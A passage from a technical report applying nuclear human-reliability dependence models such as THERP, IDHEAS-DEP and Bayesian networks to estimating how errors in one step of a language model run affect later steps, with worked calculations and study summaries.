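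*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives broader evidence for outside checkers. It compares models verifying their own solutions, solutions from related models, and solutions from other model families, and finds that checking across families often helps more. Models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Stronger models are less effective at verifying their own solutions and more effective at verifying solutions from other families.

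This seems to conflict with Tsui's result that training on reasoning nearly removed the blind spot, but the two studies test different situations. Tsui's models continued from a planted error and could work out the answer again, whereas a verifier judges a complete solution. A model can be good at correcting an error partway through a solution and still accept a finished solution that looks like one of its own.

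Different models can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, the figure was over 99.8%. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

Those agreement rates do not give a value of d, because they cover only questions both models got wrong. Two models might fail together no more often than chance, yet always choose the same tempting wrong option when they do.

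Majority voting is less reliable when models agree on the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time (own calculation).

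### External tests

An external test, such as running a program or comparing a total with a database, can add information that no model supplied. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how much a test's misses depend on a model's errors, so this report gives no value of d for external tests.

Guo and colleagues offer the closest evidence. On their swapping puzzles, models that could use tools were right 76% to 94% of the time, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone. The tool did the work instead of checking it, so in the calculation above it lowers the step's error rate. The results don't show how dependent a check would be on the step. Serval's reminders of the true count are closer to a check, but they supplied the right value before the model answered.

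An automated test can also share an error with the program it checks. If a model misreads a specification and writes both the program and its tests, the tests may contain the same misreading and miss the error, even though the computer runs them correctly. Tests written from the specification by someone else avoid this source of dependence.

### Voting on a million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show that repeated answers from one model can be used to complete a million-step task correctly when the errors in those answers are nearly independent. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

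Each move went to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, which received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, but none of the earlier reasoning. This removes most of the ways an earlier error could affect later steps. The model answered each step repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and that answer became the input to the next step.

If each vote is wrong with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with probability

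1/[1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ],

where k is the required lead. For p = 0.001 and k = 3, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so a million-step run would be faultless 99.9% of the time.

That calculation is valid only if the votes on a step are independent, and its result is extremely sensitive to this assumption. Under THERP's low dependence, which barely affects an ordinary check, a vote that follows a wrong vote would be wrong with probability 0.051. The first three votes would then all be wrong on about 2.6 steps in a million (0.001 × 0.051 × 0.051). If those wrong votes agreed with each other, a million-step run would get two or three steps wrong on average and would rarely finish without an error.

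Meyerson and colleagues tested whether errors were independent before the full run by having the model answer 10,000 sampled steps twice. No step was wrong both times. But at an error rate of around 1 in 1,000, the first pass would have contained only about ten errors, too few to rule out low or even moderate dependence.

In the full run, if errors were independent and all steps equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps. Both were wrong at many more steps when the software accepted very long answers, and at even more when it repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced these double errors. The benefit came mainly from removing shared failures, since overlong answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate.

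With those answers discarded, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One step needed 18 votes. In its published wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2. Two wrong answers moved the same wrong disk but recorded different positions afterwards. Votes counted as equal only if they matched exactly, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates and the right answer eventually took the lead.

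The extra votes at this step came from the same model reading nearly the same prompt, so adding more could not remove whatever made the list easy to misread. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes in such cases. They did not need to here, partly because the task is unusually uniform, with a known strategy and answers that a program can compare exactly.

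## When the five levels do not fit, and what to use instead

The reliability calculations assume that each step in a run depends only on the one before it. Counts of neighbouring steps can't test this assumption, because the model has two adjustable numbers, p and d, and some choice of them will reproduce any two observed error rates, as long as the rate after an error is the higher one. Testing it requires looking at longer stretches of history, steps further apart, or different kinds of step.

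Hamza's doctoral thesis on nuclear plants, *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, explains why only the previous step counts in THERP. An error shows that the operator is in an error-prone state, and that state ends as soon as the operator gets a task right.

### Four tests on recorded runs

If only the previous step matters, the error rate after a correct step should be the same whether the step before that was right or wrong. The table shows the error rate at the third step of a run in three invented cases. The first is THERP's chain with p = 0.1 and d = 0.071. In the second, the error rate starts at 0.08 and rises by 0.08 after each error. The third is the mixture of easy and hard runs described earlier, in which no error affects another.

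| Two previous steps, older first | THERP's chain | Every earlier error counts | Easy and hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.086 |
| Wrong, right | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| Right, wrong | 0.164 | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0.164 | 0.240 | 0.178 |

A clear difference between the top two rows rules out the chain but doesn't explain the difference. The bottom row provides some evidence about the cause. If errors add up, a second error raises the rate as much as the first did, whereas in the mixture it adds little, because one error already makes it likely that the run is hard. But two errors in a row are rare, and an effect that levels off after one error would look like the mixture. Planting errors further back while keeping the last step correct is a more reliable test. Under THERP's assumptions, the planted errors would leave the next step's error rate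 unchanged.

The next test is whether the gap between the error rate after an error and the rate after a success shrinks to dʲ at j steps. With a d of 0.06, the gap at two steps should be 0.0036, or practically zero, so under low dependence the researcher only has to check whether any gap remains. With 10,000 pairs the standard error is about 0.01, so a remaining gap of 0.03 would be detectable. The GPT-4o biographies studied by Zhao, Liu and colleagues pass this test. The gap can also rise again after shrinking, a pattern that no value of d between 0 and 1 produces. For example, an agent that repeats a cycle of planning, editing and testing might show a second peak three steps after an error, when it returns to the same kind of work.

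A researcher can check whether one value of d fits all pairs by estimating d separately for each kind of pair, such as an edit followed by another edit and an edit followed by a test. Resampling whole runs then shows whether the difference between two estimates could be due to chance. Comparing 20 kinds of pair at the usual 5% level can be expected to produce about one false alarm. Yang and Park had too few joint failures for such a comparison. If d also carries over between tasks, the gap between the two error rates will be the same in an easy and a hard version of one task.

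THERP also leaves out errors that make the next step less likely to fail. A model that reads an error message and slows down might fail on 15% of steps after an error and 25% after a success, which gives a d of −0.10. Before accepting a negative value, the researcher should rule out the downward bias from averaging short runs. An estimator that replaces negative results with zero, as Yang and Park's does, would hide the effect. Testing for a negative d works only where errors are common, because at p = 0.01 the lowest possible d is about −0.01, no larger than the standard error from 10,000 steps.

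### Error rates that depend on the whole history

If old errors keep their influence, a natural alternative is to let every one of them count. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, describe this with a recurrence. The failure probability at step t is

qₜ = q + c × (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₜ₋₁),

where q is the failure probability when all earlier steps are correct and c is the amount that each earlier error adds. Going from one step to the next adds c × qₜ to the sum, so each probability is 1 + c times the one before, and

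qₜ = q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹.

With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the formula gives an average failure probability of 1% at the first step, 2.5% at the twentieth and 10.9% at the fiftieth. A 50-step run would contain about 2.1 errors on average, compared with 0.5 if the probability stayed at 1%. By step 96 the formula gives a probability above 1, and Liu and colleagues say that it holds only while the predicted values stay below 1.

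Under THERP's formulas, by contrast, the average error rate stays at p throughout the run. In data from equally hard steps, the recurrence is therefore recognizable by an overall error rate that climbs with the step number while the rate in runs still free of errors stays flat. The climb alone is weak evidence, because later steps may be harder.

Liu and colleagues did not fit q or c to data. They call the recurrence a qualitative approximation and list several ways it simplifies real models. It assumes that errors add up linearly, that they never fade from the context, and that all steps start out equally hard. Their experiments can't test the recurrence because they scored complete answers in the arithmetic tasks and did not observe errors within a run.

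They also gave four DeepSeek models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. The models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the prompt contained nothing from the first, and 57.2% of the time when it included an answer to the first. Earlier work in the context evidently doesn't always lower accuracy, though the two prompts also had different instructions, and some of the included answers were wrong.

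A variant uses the share of earlier steps that were wrong instead of their number. If the error rate is 0.01 plus 0.4 times that share, one error among ten earlier steps adds 0.04, but one among 100 adds only 0.004, so each error has less effect as the number of correct steps grows. The average error rate levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7%, whereas in the recurrence it keeps growing. Sinha and colleagues varied the share of planted errors at turn 100, where ten errors and a tenth of all answers are nearly the same thing, so their results can't distinguish the two versions. Repeating the experiment with the same number of errors at turns 20, 50 and 100 would distinguish them.

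To fit either version to recorded runs, a researcher can predict each error from whether the previous step was wrong and how many earlier steps were wrong. THERP's chain uses only the previous step. The number of earlier errors can also appear to matter because some runs are harder than others, so the researcher should compare only repeated attempts at the same task, and then confirm the result by planting errors.

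Nuclear analysts use a rough version of the same idea in SPAR-H, which sets a minimum dependence level when several errors occur in a series. According to Hamza, the third error must have at least moderate dependence and the fourth at least high.

### Runs that break and recover

A different model keeps the two-state chain but changes what the states mean. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a partial solution valid if it contains no unresolved error and invalid otherwise. At each step, a valid solution breaks with probability b, and an invalid one is repaired with probability r.

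| State now | Valid after the next step | Invalid after the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 − b | b |
| Invalid | r | 1 − r |

The chance of being invalid after the next step is 1 − r from an invalid state and b from a valid one. The difference between these probabilities is the chain's degree of dependence, so

d = 1 − b − r.

Setting b equal to THERP's error rate after a success, p(1 − d), gives p = b/(b + r), the share of steps at which a very long run is invalid. The value of d is negative when b + r exceeds 1, as it would if the model often introduced errors and repaired almost all of them immediately.

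The algebra is the same as THERP's, but this d measures how long a faulty state lasts. It counts steps that do correct work on a wrong value, which an estimate of fresh errors leaves out. In the running total with a 1% error rate and no corrections, b is 0.01 and r is 0, so d is 0.99, the same as when every step is scored against the true total.

For predicting whether a run will end correctly, that broader meaning is an advantage. If a run starts valid and b and r stay constant, the probability that it is invalid after t steps is

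p(1 − dᵗ).

If b = 0.02 and r = 0.10, then d = 0.88 and p = 0.167. By step 20, about 33% of runs will have broken at least once, but only about 15% will be invalid, because the model will have repaired the rest. A formula that treats the first error as final would give a failure rate of 33%.

Serval's counter experiment fits this description well. The model did not repair the altered count on its own, but it did almost immediately when Serval supplied the last valid count before each message. The reminder changed r, and an estimate of d from fresh errors would not have shown this.

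Gan and colleagues trained a process reward model, a language model that scores the steps of a solution, to predict the probabilities b and r for each step from the text, instead of using the same two values throughout. With separate values, the influence of an early state on a later one is the product of 1 − b − r over the steps in between, rather than dʲ. A single step with a high chance of repair can remove most of that influence.

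The training data contained human labels for individual steps, taken from PRM800K, and a larger number of solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was right. PRM800K annotators stop at the first error, so their labels contain almost no information about repair. The model had to learn about repair mostly from the final results.

In one of their tests, Gan and colleagues had a small model write mathematics solutions step by step, and the scorer kept the best four partial solutions at each stage. With twelve continuations of each, this search solved 79.8% of the problems in the standard MATH500 set, against 75.8% with the best competing scorer. When the task was to pick the best of several finished solutions, the lead was smaller, 74.4% to 74.1%.

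The version with the repair probability fixed at zero, so that a broken solution stayed broken, tests the repair term more directly.

| Task | Score with repair | Score without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best finished solution | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| Guiding a step-by-step search | 72.2 | 68.9 |
| Finding errors (ProcessBench) | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Rewarding steps during training | 65.4 | 63.2 |

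The scores fell on every task, most of all in the search, where discarding a partial solution that could still recover hurts performance. This is good evidence that a useful model of reasoning needs to allow for recovery from errors. The scores measure only how well the predictions separate good solutions from bad ones, not how often models recover. Gan and colleagues also compared the predictions with about 10,000 pairs of steps labelled by another language model, Qwen3-32B. Predicted repair was generally higher where Qwen3-32B had labelled a repair, but those labels may contain mistakes.

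The two-state version doesn't record new errors made while a solution is already invalid, because they don't change its state. To test for self-conditioning, where errors make further errors more likely, a researcher has to count new errors within invalid stretches separately and compare their rate with b.

### The NRC's model of changed context

Human reliability analysts ran into the same problems with fixed levels, and the NRC responded with a method called IDHEAS-DEP. The analyst starts by asking how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action, rather than by choosing a level (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*). If nothing changes, the analyst adds no dependence.

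The method distinguishes three kinds of change, and each has a plausible counterpart in a language model run. The counterparts in the right-hand column are unvalidated proposals.

| Kind of dependency | In a nuclear plant | In a language model run |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential | The first failure leaves less time or adds extra work | A failed edit leaves a program that no longer runs |
| Cognitive | The crew carries a wrong picture of the plant into the next action | The model has taken miles for kilometres and builds on it |
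| Resource-sharing | Both actions need the same staff, tools or water | A failed attempt has used up most of the context or the allowed tool calls |

The analyst looks for these changes wherever the two actions share a system, a time, a crew, a location or a procedure. Each change that applies gets an impact value. *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) lists all the values. For example, a crew's wrong picture of the situation has a value of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on how closely the thinking behind the two actions is linked. Time pressure adds nothing if the crew has more than four times as long as it needs, and 0.1 if it has less than twice as long.

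The analyst then combines the values P₁, P₂ and so on with the basic error probability p:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…

If d stands for 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…, this expression becomes THERP's formula, p + d(1 − p), except that the analyst builds d from named causes instead of choosing it as a whole. Suppose using the same crew has a cognitive impact of 0.1 on the second action and the shared system adds another of 0.05. Then d is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.145, almost exactly THERP's moderate level. With every impact in the table at its highest value, d would reach about 0.82 (calculated here). A separate rule assigns complete dependence when a faulty procedure is the likely reason for the first failure, the second action uses the same procedure, and nobody has a chance to recover in between.

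The impact values describe control room crews, so there is no reason to expect them to hold for software. The formula could still be useful with measured values. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails on 2% of steps in normal conditions, 12% when its notes contain a wrong assumption, and 7% when its context is nearly full. If the two problems act separately, the formula predicts a failure rate of 16.5% when both are present. A much higher measured rate would show that they make each other worse. A researcher can get the real rates by creating each condition on purpose.

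IDHEAS-DEP also changes THERP's rule about success. Kichline and colleagues let a correct action break the dependence only if it is relevant, meaning it could help correct the crew's misunderstanding. A repair in the plant may not correct a misunderstanding in the control room. Likewise, if a model misreads a specification and then fixes a spelling mistake in another file, that success is no reason to expect the model to correct its misreading. Researchers can test this by comparing error rates after relevant and irrelevant successes.

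The method still works on pairs of failures. With three or more, the analyst either adjusts each failure for the one before it or groups the earlier failures as one event. When information is missing, the rule is to choose the high value, which suits a safety assessment better than predicting how a model will behave.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network goes further and puts the causes themselves into the calculation. It is a diagram of events and conditions joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each one. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, use such networks to separate a condition that two actions share, such as a confusing procedure, from one that the first failure creates, such as stress. For a shared condition with possible states z, the error rate after an error is

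P(B fails | A failed) = Σ P(B fails | z) × P(z | A failed).

The sum is over all states. If the first failure changes the condition, the formula has the same form, but z is the state after that failure.

Ambiguous instructions can make a language model's errors correlate even when no error causes another. Suppose 10% of tasks contain an ambiguous instruction, and the model fails on 30% of steps in those tasks and on 1% of steps in the others. After one error, the probability that the task contains one rises from 10% to 77%, and the next step fails 23% of the time. After one success, the next step fails 3.1% of the time. This gives a d of 0.20, which is nearest to moderate dependence.

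The prediction for the step after that differs sharply from THERP's. If the model makes an error and then gets a step right, the following step still fails 21% of the time, because one success only slightly weakens the evidence that the instruction is ambiguous. THERP's chain would return the failure rate to 3.1%.

Cheng and colleagues apply the method to operators who must open steam relief valves by hand after a plant loses all AC power. Stress and poor teamwork can affect both the communication beforehand and the work on the valves. When the communication succeeds, stress and poor teamwork become slightly less likely, and the calculated chance of working on the wrong valve falls from 0.0004566 to 0.0004468.

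This drop of about 2% is too large because of a calculation mistake. After an observed success, the probabilities of the conditions have to be divided by the chance of that success, 0.987, but the published calculation divides by 1. The probability of poor teamwork should fall from 0.438 to 0.436, but the paper gives 0.430. The direction of the change is right, and THERP's success formula already lowers the next error rate by 5% even at low dependence. However, Kichline and colleagues say that current practice gives no such credit for success.

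An observed communication failure would have changed the estimates far more, raising the probability of poor teamwork to 0.60 and that of high stress from 0.333 to 0.79 (calculated here from the same published table). When errors are rare, a success hardly changes the estimates because it was already expected.

To use a network on language model runs, a researcher has to decide in advance which conditions matter and find the error rate for every combination of them. Some conditions are easy to set on purpose, such as a vague instruction, a long context or a failed tool call. Others, such as whether a problem is unfamiliar to the model, are much harder to observe.

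### The case for keeping the levels

That need for data is the best argument for THERP's levels. A network with six yes-or-no conditions can require a table of 64 error rates for a single type of step, while the chain needs only two numbers. Thirty recorded errors are too few to estimate 64 rates. Cheng and colleagues, who want to replace fixed levels, grant that the levels are simple and fit easily into existing risk assessments. IDHEAS-DEP still sorts its impacts into low, medium and high, and ASEP, an older simplified method, uses only three of THERP's five levels.

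Rough levels also prevent the most serious mistake, assuming independence without checking. Hamza describes low dependence as THERP's default when an analyst can't be sure two tasks are independent. At p = 0.01, an analyst who mistakenly picks low instead of moderate still gets much closer to the correct joint error probability than one who multiplies the two error probabilities.

This defence applies only to a first estimate. Once someone has thousands of labelled steps, rounding a measured d of 0.10 to 1/7 loses information for no benefit.

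### Choosing a model

1. Calculate the reliability of the procedure at all five levels. If the decision is the same every time, stop there. The NRC guidance has a similar shortcut, in which the analyst sets the second failure's probability to 1 and skips the dependence analysis if the final result doesn't change. Trying only zero and complete dependence isn't always enough, because the risk of two errors in a row can be highest in between.

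2. If the level matters but there are few recorded errors, use a level as a guess and also report the result for its neighbours. Low is reasonable for fresh errors in successive steps, given THERP's default and the 0.058 from Guo and colleagues. High is reasonable for a model left to notice its own mistake in the same context, unless its training included corrections, since Tsui's average for models without reasoning training was 0.645.

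3. With about 100 errors or more that have a scorable next step, estimate d. At p = 0.01, that is enough to tell low dependence from moderate, because the expected error rates after an error are 6% and 15% and the standard error is 2 to 4 percentage points.

4. Test the estimate on longer histories and different kinds of step. If d differs between kinds of pair, keep the formula and give each kind its own value.

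5. Change the model if the chain still doesn't fit. If older errors matter even after a correct step, and the effect survives a comparison within the same task, use the number or share of earlier errors. If the aim is to predict whether a run ends correctly and the model often repairs its work, use break and repair probabilities. If a known condition, such as an ambiguous instruction, accounts for the clusters, measure the error rate with and without it.
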